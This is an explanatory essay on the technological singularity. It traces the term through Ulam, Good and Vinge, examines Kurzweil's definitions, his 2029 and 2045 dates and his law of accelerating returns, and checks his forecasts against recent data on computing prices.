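# The technological singularity: Kurzweil's definition and dates, and Schmidhuber's Omega point

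## Where the word "singularity" comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future threshold beyond which machine intelligence drives technical change faster than people can understand it. Authors disagree about whether it is an event or a period, whether machines bring it about alone or people take part by enhancing their own minds, and whether to welcome or fear it. Many of the proposed dates fall before the middle of this century.

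Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, popularized the term, mainly through his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses it to mean a future period of change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, which he dates to 2045.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, is best known for long short-term memory, a neural network design he published with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997. He has pointed out that historic turning points seem to come at ever shorter intervals, converging on a date around 2040. He calls this date the Omega point, a term from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He is also wary of such patterns, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits him with the warning that curves like Kurzweil's can get their shape from the choice of data.

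### A quantity that becomes infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no ordinary value. A simple example is 1/(T − t), where t is the time that has passed and T is a fixed date. If T is ten years away, the function starts at 0.1 and reaches only 0.2 after five years. It reaches 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years. At ten years, the formula would require dividing by zero. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply toward a vertical line at T, called a vertical asymptote, and passes every finite height before T. Growth of this shape is hyperbolic, and the date T is a finite-time singularity.

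Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so a quantity that doubles every year now will still double every year a century from now. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but the quantity is still finite at every date, as it is in exponential growth.

| Years passed (t) | Hyperbolic: 1/(10 − t) | Exponential: 2^t | Double-exponential: 2^(2^t) |
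|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 9 | 1 | 512 | a number of 155 digits |
| 10 | infinite | 1,024 | a number of 309 digits |
| 20 | the rising curve has ended | 1,048,576 | a number of 315,653 digits |

The hyperbolic column has by far the smallest numbers for almost the whole decade, but it is the only one that becomes infinite. The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Because each interval is half the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. The double-exponential quantity also doubles faster and faster, but its doubling times shrink more slowly, in the long run in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into any finite period.

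Hutter defines a singularity in the strict sense, as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He repeats an argument by Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky for how one might come about. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and computers as able as people take over the research. After two years their speed has doubled, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent computing speed from becoming infinite, but he thinks computers are so far from the physical limits that the world would change vastly before they reached them.

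Most talk of a singularity is looser than the mathematical sense. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, says the word was first used for a point where exponential progress approaches "something resembling a vertical limit", but an exponential curve has no such limit, however steep it looks. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) likewise objects that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity, since many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. A graph that bends upward is therefore weak evidence for a singularity in the strict sense unless one knows which kind of curve it is.

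### A horizon that hides what lies behind it

The other picture comes from physics. Some stars end by collapsing under their own gravity into a black hole. In *Introducing the black hole*, Ruffini and Wheeler (1971) described an imaginary observer who falls in with the star's matter. Once he crosses a critical surface, the horizon, no force can hold him back, and he sees the matter crushed to indefinitely high density. That final state is the singularity, and the horizon is the boundary around it. Light cannot get out across the horizon, so someone who stays outside never sees what happens within.

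As a metaphor for the future, the centre of a black hole suggests a quantity that becomes infinite, as in the mathematical case, while the horizon suggests a point beyond which an observer cannot see, though nothing need become infinite there. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, takes the horizon as the better explanation of the metaphor and compares the arrival of superhuman minds to crossing it. The image is still in use. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a sceptical essay by a mathematician, quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying four months later that it was past the horizon.

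Eden also says the word originally came from black holes and owes little to mathematics. The historical record only partly supports this.

### Ulam's memory of a conversation

The idea that technical progress speeds up is older than talk of singularities. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. *Making AI Inevitable* counts this law as one of the forerunners of later forecasts.

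The word "singularity" appears in a tribute that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend John von Neumann died in February 1957. Von Neumann was also a mathematician and had worked on early electronic computers. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He writes that this progress gives the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on.

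That sentence is the only source, and later authors have relied heavily on it. Eden, for example, writes that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival. Ulam wrote only that progress appeared to be approaching a singularity. He gave no date, did not make clear which of the two men chose the word, and did not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. Ulam (1957) was also writing from memory, and he apologised in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for having produced the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

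"Essential singularity" is also a technical term. In complex analysis, it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, whereas the singularity of 1/(T − t) is a pole, a milder kind. It is impossible to know now whether the two friends had the technical meaning in mind. But they were mathematicians, and physicists did not commonly speak of "black holes" until about a decade later, so this first use seems more likely to have come from mathematics than from physics.

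### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines that design better machines had a separate origin. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) remarked that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the result could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter.

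Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) argued that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would then be enough to build one with the intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would be enough for the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling but probably did not. By "explosive" he meant only that science would advance far faster than ever before, not that anything would become infinite.

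His best-known version came in 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The central passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post on the paper, reproduces, runs in three steps:

- An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
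- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first two steps do imply that the machine could build a better one. The explosion also requires that each generation improve on the last by a worthwhile amount, and that the improvements not take longer and longer to find. Good asserted this with the word "unquestionably" but gave no argument for it in the passage. His definition also compares the machine with individual people, but large groups design real computers, so a machine that outdid every individual engineer might still fall short of the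 profession as a whole. Hutter's list of obstacles, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, includes both diminishing returns and limits to intelligence.

Later authors use slightly different terms from Good's. Human-level AI is a machine that matches people across intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, the successor to Good's "ultraintelligent machine", far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every such task. Recursive self-improvement is the process Good described, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. Good did not use the word "singularity" in his argument, but Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

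### Vinge joins the word to the machines

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In January 1983, the magazine *Omni* published his short opinion piece, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Eden's account of the word is therefore right in Vinge's case, because he was referring to the singularity of physics. *Making AI Inevitable* calls the piece the first published statement that the singularity is bound to come, and finds it odd that Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the technical means, which he thought nobody could yet predict.

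Ten years later, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might grow so close that the pair counts as superhuman; or biology might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his date on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

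The range is so wide partly because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen. Instead, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The period that followed would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

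Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that superhuman intelligence would cause such a break. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap like the one between people and animals, and would build yet more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge loosely calls this process an "exponential runaway", but steps that keep getting shorter mean growth faster than exponential, and the paper does not settle whether that growth would stay finite.

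In a remark preserved by Elon University, Vinge says he uses the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In his 1993 paper, he describes it as the point where people must discard their models of the world. The paper quotes both Ulam's account of von Neumann and Good. Vinge thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Good, in his view, understood that machine intelligence could run away but did not pursue the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

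### Three ideas in one word

By 1993, the word "singularity" covered three ideas from different sources. Adams and Ulam had both described acceleration. Unpredictability also grew out of Ulam's remark: he wrote that human affairs could not continue, and Vinge turned this into a claim about what people can know. The idea of self-improving machines came from Good. Eden reviews many later accounts and arrives at nearly the same list: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

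The three do not depend on one another. A steady exponential trend is highly predictable, and Vinge relied on one to date an event he called unknowable. A machine could improve its successors very slowly. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses among the critics, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will come, but sees no reason to think this step matters more on a cosmic scale than earlier leaps in complexity.

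## What Kurzweil means by the singularity

Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity by its effect on human life. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He expects the change to reach everything from business models to death. His singularity also involves acceleration, self-improving machines and a limit on what people can foresee.

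That definition does not mention intelligent machines, but they are central to *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), a shorter text written as questions and answers. In it, Kurzweil predicts that within 25 years machine intelligence will match the range and subtlety of human intelligence and then far surpass it. He also predicts that tiny robots will work inside people's bodies and brains, and that people will merge with their technology. The questioner asks whether this is the singularity, and Kurzweil answers, "No, that's just the precursor." He says the singularity will come when machines have redesigned themselves so many times, and at such an increasing pace, that people who have not added machine intelligence to their brains can no longer follow technical progress. He sets the date at 2045.

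### Why surpassing people is not enough

Kurzweil distinguishes the singularity from the point at which AI reaches human level. In a 2009 interview, Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said that the singularity is "not just that point" at which a machine equals a person. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him predicting human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when people will multiply their intelligence by merging with the machines. Popular accounts often reduce the singularity to the moment when machines become cleverer than people. HowStuffWorks' *The Singularity by 2045, Plus 6 Other Ray Kurzweil Predictions* explains it as "artificial intelligence surpassing human intelligence" and dates it to 2045. The Futurism article gives much the same explanation just after quoting Kurzweil.

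The short version therefore merges two forecasts sixteen years apart. A reader who relied on it would think either that Kurzweil predicts the singularity for around 2029 or that he expects machines to stay below human level until 2045.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so by his standard Kurzweil's precursor to it, human-level AI, would probably qualify already. Kurzweil's criterion for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instantly solving any mathematical problem would give it away. "Human-level" therefore means that the machine has caught up with people even in its weakest areas, and he expects it to be far ahead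 of the best humans in most fields by then.

### From human-level AI to merger

The sequence begins with hardware and software that together match the brain. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview with Tom Peters's organization about the 2005 book, Kurzweil put the necessary computing power at 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. For the software, he relied on brain research. Scanners had become sharp enough to show individual connections between neurons at work, and researchers were turning such data into working models, region by region. He cited a computer simulation of fifteen regions involved in hearing, whose results on the same tests were close to those of human listeners. He proposed that engineers learn the brain's methods and add them to their existing techniques, rather than copy a particular person's brain into a computer.

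By 2024, Kurzweil was naming large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as steps toward human-level AI. Their developers trained them on huge quantities of data rather than assembling them from models of brain regions. His expected route to human-level AI had changed, but the date and the rest of the sequence stayed the same.

A machine that gains the human strengths, chiefly the recognition of subtle patterns, also keeps the strengths of a computer. Kurzweil's favourite example is copying. His engineers spent years teaching one set of computers to understand speech, correcting their errors as one would a child's. Anyone could then load the finished software onto another machine, whereas each child has to learn from scratch. Electronic signals also travel at least three million times faster than signals between neurons.

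Kurzweil argues that a machine able to do engineering as well as people could read its own source code and improve it, that the improved machine could do the same, and that each round would take less time than the last. This is the intelligence explosion described by Good, whose argument Kurzweil quotes in the same chapter. To convey the speed, he imagines 1,000 scientists who are each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and think 1,000 times faster. For them, a calendar year would be like a millennium. If they thought a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. Both figures follow from the speed alone (a million hours are about 114 years) and assume that research is limited by how fast scientists think. A scientist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for a cell culture to grow, unless simulation can replace the experiment.

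Kurzweil also uses the redesign loop to answer critics who told him that progress could not keep accelerating, because people would be unable to keep up. He agrees that unenhanced people would fall behind, but thinks the acceleration would continue because machines would be doing the work.

Kurzweil also expects machine intelligence to enter the brain. In 2005 he expected billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The machine part of a person's mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would predominate in the 2030s. In the 2024 book he instead describes a connection between the cloud and the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he associates with abstract thought. Remote computers would act as additional layers of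 virtual neurons. He still expects nanotechnology to make this possible, and still places it in the 2030s, alongside self-improving AI.

This link explains why the word "unenhanced" matters in Kurzweil's definition. In the 2005 chapter he says that history appears to rupture from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity", and in 2024 he adds that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. People who had extended their minds would be able to follow what was happening, so the singularity would look like a break only to those who had not. This differs greatly from Good's picture, in which the machines leave all human beings behind.

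### How the merger moved to the centre

Kurzweil wrote about the merger of humans and machines before he predicted a singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls that his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989), ended with the prospect of machine intelligence. He describes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as a book about the increasingly intimate connection between biological and artificial intelligence. It also forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The 2005 book combined machine intelligence, as the precursor, with the merger under the name "singularity".

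Even in 2005, Kurzweil was inconsistent about how the merger relates to the singularity. In the questions and answers, the merger is part of the precursor. In the book chapter, the singularity is "the culmination of the merger" and also results from it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, repeats the definition about the pace of change in slightly different words, then immediately discusses people combining their brain power with that of machines. By 2024 he had reversed the emphasis. He begins with people merging with AI and expanding their intelligence and consciousness beyond easy comprehension, and writes: "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." A 2025 review of the 2024 book for the Cato Institute applies the newer meaning to the 2005 book, explaining his use of "singularity" there as a metaphor for the merger.

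The two versions share most of their content, but they put different things first. In the earlier one, a rate of change defines the singularity and the merger helps to bring it about. In the later one, the merger itself is the defining event, and it is an event rather than a period. (He had used the word "event" in 2005 as well, though not in the definition.)

Self-improving machines would not need brain implants to keep improving, so Kurzweil needs a separate reason to expect humans to merge with them. He forecasts that people will want the extra capacity, and he also uses the word "human" broadly. He holds that the machines will be human even if they are not biological, because they come from human civilization, and he told Tom Peters's organization that he dislikes the term "transhumanist" because it suggests something beyond humanity. In this sense, "our" intelligence grows whenever the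 machines' does, whether or not anyone has a computer connected to their brain.

### The fifth of six epochs

Kurzweil places the singularity within a six-epoch history of the universe, which he described in 2005 and again, more briefly, in 2024. Each epoch stores and processes information in a new way, using what the previous epoch produced.

| Epoch | Where the information lies | How the epoch begins |
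|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms | Atoms form, a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Molecules begin to copy themselves, several billion years ago |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Early animals recognise patterns |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | People make simple mechanisms |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology, including the brain's | A machine passes the Turing test, by 2029 |
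| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | Intelligence spreads from Earth after the singularity |

Kurzweil calls the mechanism "indirection", meaning that evolution produced computers through intermediate steps. It produced DNA, which guided the development of brains, and people with brains and thumbs built the computers. Each stage also works faster than the one before, which he explains by his law of accelerating returns. The most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, whereas in 2005 he estimated that computing capacity was doubling roughly every year. In his sixth epoch, intelligence turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as physics allows, and spreads as fast as the speed of light permits.

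The scheme makes the merger look like the next step in a long sequence rather than a break with the past. But Kurzweil identified the first four epochs in hindsight, knowing what each had led to, so their order does not show that technology must next merge with brains rather than continue without them.

It also complicates the date. In 2005 he wrote that the singularity will begin with the fifth epoch. In 2024 he wrote that passing the Turing test, which he expects in 2029, will bring humanity to the fifth epoch. Together, these statements would mean that the singularity starts in 2029. The most plausible reading is that the fifth epoch is a long transition and that 2045 is when he thinks the change will have become profound enough to be called the singularity.

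### A metaphor that implies no infinity

Kurzweil uses the function y = 1/x to illustrate a mathematical singularity, but he says his own singularity differs because growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". In the 2024 book he calls the term a metaphor and says that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He therefore agrees with critics who object that an exponential curve has no vertical asymptote.

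Kurzweil borrows the idea of a horizon from physics and uses it to mean a limit on what people can grasp with their present minds. He does not go as far as Vinge, who claims that everything beyond the horizon is unknowable. Kurzweil thinks that looking past it is difficult but possible, and he argues that physicists have drawn sound conclusions about black holes without visiting one. This comparison supports his view less than he suggests, because physicists reason about black holes with equations they have tested elsewhere, and nobody has a comparable theory of what minds far more capable than ours would do. He still makes confident statements about such minds, for example that they will revere their biological heritage.

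Kurzweil also describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, which comes after a bend he calls the knee of the curve. An exponential curve has no such phase. If a quantity doubles every year, the last ten years of a forty-year graph account for more than 99.9 percent of the rise, so the curve seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge. On a sixty-year graph, those same ten years look flat. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that technology was just reaching the knee, and in 2024 he placed the start of the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s, but either date can be made to look right by choosing where the graph ends.

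The definition works without the vertical phase. If progress keeps speeding up and the human brain does not, progress must at some point become too fast for a brain to follow. That point depends on what it means to follow progress, which Kurzweil leaves open, and not on how anyone draws the graph.

### A billion times or millions of times

Kurzweil's figures for 2045 have also changed. In the 2005 questions and answers, he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. In 2024, he predicted that people would extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. The two figures measure different things, so the smaller one does not necessarily mean that he lowered his forecast.

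AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the book's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It traces the 2005 figure to a comparison between the computing capacity that industry will produce in one year and the capacity of all living human brains, which Kurzweil puts at 10^26 calculations per second. AI Impacts points out that this compares a year's production with an existing stock, though the result would change little if computers last only a few years. The comparison includes all the machine capacity produced that year, even in machines with no connection to a person.

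The 2024 figure is the computing power that people will have added to their minds, as a multiple of their biological capacity. Both figures could be true. If machines had a billion times the capacity of all human brains and people had connected a few thousandths of that capacity to their own minds, the average mind would have grown a few millionfold.

That reconciliation works for the original wording but not for everything Kurzweil said between the two books. He told Tom Peters's organization that the billionfold figure was the ratio of the nonbiological to the biological part of "our intelligence". In 2009 he told Big Think that the intelligence of the whole human-machine civilization would have expanded a billionfold. In the statement that Futurism quotes, he says humans will multiply their own "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with AI. This last claim and the 2024 claim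 concern the same quantity, and the figure for it fell from a billion to millions. The introduction and first chapter of the 2024 book give no reason for the smaller number.

All these statements also treat computing capacity as if it were intelligence. Kurzweil warns in 2005 that capacity only makes intelligence possible and does not determine it alone. A computer with a billion times the capacity might solve a problem a billion times faster, or it might search somewhat further and still fail. The phrase "a billion times more intelligent" has no definite meaning without a scale for measuring intelligence.

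### What an observer could check

Parts of the sequence can be tested fairly directly. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, under agreed rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than other versions of the test. Doctors could count the people who have brain implants, and engineers could measure how much computing the implants add. Economists could estimate how much computing capacity industry produces in a year. Comparing that capacity with human brains is less certain, because Kurzweil's estimates for one brain span a factor of 100. But if capacity doubles every year, that uncertainty moves a date by less than seven years.

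Kurzweil's threshold for the singularity is harder to test. According to AI Impacts, the book's argument implies that by the early 2030s industry will produce as much computing capacity every year as all human brains possess. Kurzweil says this will not expand human intelligence profoundly enough to be the singularity, but that a billion times as much in the mid-2040s will. AI Impacts finds it unclear why only the larger amount would be enough. The billionfold figure makes some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened, but it does not identify a particular year.

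The phrase "unable to follow" has a similar problem, because no single person in 2005 could follow all of science and engineering. Kurzweil jokes about this in the dialogue that ends his chapter. Molly, a character living in 2004, asks how she will know that the singularity is coming. He tells her that she will have a million emails in her inbox, and she replies that she is nearly there. A usable test would have to specify who must be unable to follow what. For example, it could be whether a team of unenhanced specialists, given a year and every explanation they ask for, could understand how a new machine works. Even then, failure would show only that the design was hard to understand, which could be true at any speed of progress.

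As for "irreversibly transformed", observers can judge that only long afterwards, and farming and printing would arguably qualify too.

The 2024 definition is easier to apply, at least in its computing part, because one could compare the capacity of an implant and its remote computers with that of a brain. There is no agreed measure for its other part, the expansion of consciousness. It is quite conceivable that in 2045 AI systems will redesign themselves faster than anyone can follow, but hardly anybody will have connected a brain to them. The singularity would then have arrived according to the 2005 questions and answers, but not according to the 2024 book.

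## The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on a general claim about how technology develops, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, each stage of an evolutionary process produces tools that help create the next, so the process speeds up. He uses "returns" to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a process, which he expects to grow exponentially. Kurzweil explained the idea at length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and revised its mathematics four years later in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

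Kurzweil thinks most people overlook this growth because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. They assume that the recent pace of change will continue, which he calls the "intuitive linear" view. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives roughly this total, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 10,240 in the tenth. If the rate rose smoothly, the total would be about 14,800. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure "a year of progress" across all of technology, so the best evidence for the law comes from computing, where Kurzweil has figures.

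### Two feedback loops

In the first loop, better tools help people make still better tools sooner. Kurzweil gives the example of computers in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and writers. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004 they were using computer workstations, which worked out many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the machines. Kurzweil sees the same loop in biology. DNA provided a way to record the results of evolution, and once the basic body plans of animals existed, organs such as the brain could evolve more quickly.

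The second loop is economic. As computing becomes cheaper, people find more uses for it and spend more on it, including on improving it. Kurzweil argues that the first loop alone would produce exponential growth, and that the second makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially.

### How five paradigms form one curve

Any method of building computers eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm and says its progress follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off. He counts five paradigms in computing.

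| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines that processed the 1890 US census |
| Relays | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Separate transistors | Computers used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

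Moore's law applies only to the last of these. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the 1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil sees this doubling as one episode in a longer trend, because computing was getting cheaper long before anyone made a chip.

If each paradigm improved computing per dollar a thousandfold before levelling off, and a new one took over every twenty years, the joined S-curves would roughly form a single exponential that doubles every two years. But if one successor came ten years late, or brought only a tenfold improvement, the long curve would bend. The S-shape of the individual curves does not guarantee regular transitions between paradigms. Kurzweil's evidence for regular transitions is that four have already happened.

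In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, and he thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Computing has kept getting cheaper since 2019, as he predicted. But the AI chips companies bought in 2025 were still integrated circuits made of silicon, not nanotubes, although manufacturers now stack some of the components.

### The equations

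The appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the two loops into a small mathematical model. It begins with three quantities:

- V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money (its price-performance).
- W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- t is time.

Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

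V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Replacing V in the second equation with c₁W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to the amount that already exists, which is the definition of exponential growth:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start and e is about 2.718. Since V is proportional to W, it grows at the same rate.

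To include the second loop, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing. He assumes that these grow exponentially, so N = c₃e^(c₄t), where c₃ is their starting level and c₄ their growth rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both the power of computing and the resources:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution, with exp[x] standing for e^x, is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

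This is double-exponential growth, because one exponential sits inside the exponent of another.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil started from the same assumptions but made an error in the last step. His formula, V = a(b^(ct))^(dt), simplifies to ab^(cdt²). Its growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially, so it is not the double exponential he called it. The appendix corrected this error.

Suppose c₁c₂ is 0.231 per year, so that computing power doubles every three years with fixed resources. If resources instead start at 1 and double every thirty years, c₄ is 0.0231 and the fraction in the exponent is 10. After thirty years, e^(c₄t) has risen from 1 to 2, so knowledge has multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000.

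| Years | Computing power, fixed resources | Computing power, growing resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 30 | 1,024 | about 22,000 |
| 60 | about 1 million | about 11 trillion |

In the right-hand column the doubling time is three years at the start, eighteen months after thirty years and nine months after sixty.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives double exponential growth without any increase in spending. He suggests that knowledge gains value from connections, as a network does when more people join it, and he models this effect by adding a term equal to knowledge, W, times its logarithm. Other versions of the model, with steeper growth, make knowledge infinite on a definite date, but he rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite.

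Kurzweil considers his assumptions conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. A better chip-making process and a better algorithm might each double the speed of a calculation, and together they would quadruple it. But his model doesn't account for discoveries becoming harder. In the model, a given amount of computing and money adds more to knowledge as computing improves, no matter how many of the easy discoveries people have already made.

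### What the prices show

To test the idea, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upward because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year when he wrote.

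He fitted this formula to the data, with S for calculations per second per $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the exponent is −5, which means slightly less than one calculation a day for $1,000. For 2000 it is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The formula also implies that the doubling time keeps shrinking, from 1.2 years in 2000 to less than eleven months in 2025.

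Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. If his latest data are from 2023, where his chart ends, this means a doubling about every sixteen months. His formula predicted a gain of roughly 220,000 times over those eighteen years. The new chart starts in 1939, and he describes its line as roughly straight, which on a logarithmic scale means ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate.

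More recent measurements come from *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimated the sales and prices of 24 kinds of AI chip from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips by the money buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

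| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Around 2000 | about 1 year |
| 2005–2023 | about 1.3 years |
| 2023–2025, AI chips only | 1.7 years |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Kurzweil's 2024 chart uses the best machine available, whereas Epoch AI averages over everything companies bought. Most of that spending went to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high. Google's TPU v6e, the cheapest computing in the data, offered about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. The figures also describe theoretical peak performance and cover only three years. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then jumped when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even so, neither recent row supports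 the claim that doubling times keep getting shorter.

The second loop is operating at full strength. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's table rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in computing therefore comes from higher spending, and a smaller part from getting more computing for each dollar.

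Kurzweil's case looks stronger when software is included. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For leading models, that cost has fallen five- to tenfold a year, much faster than better chips alone could explain. Better algorithms account for part of the difference, but so do economic forces, which can lower prices without any technical advance. According to the study, much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models.

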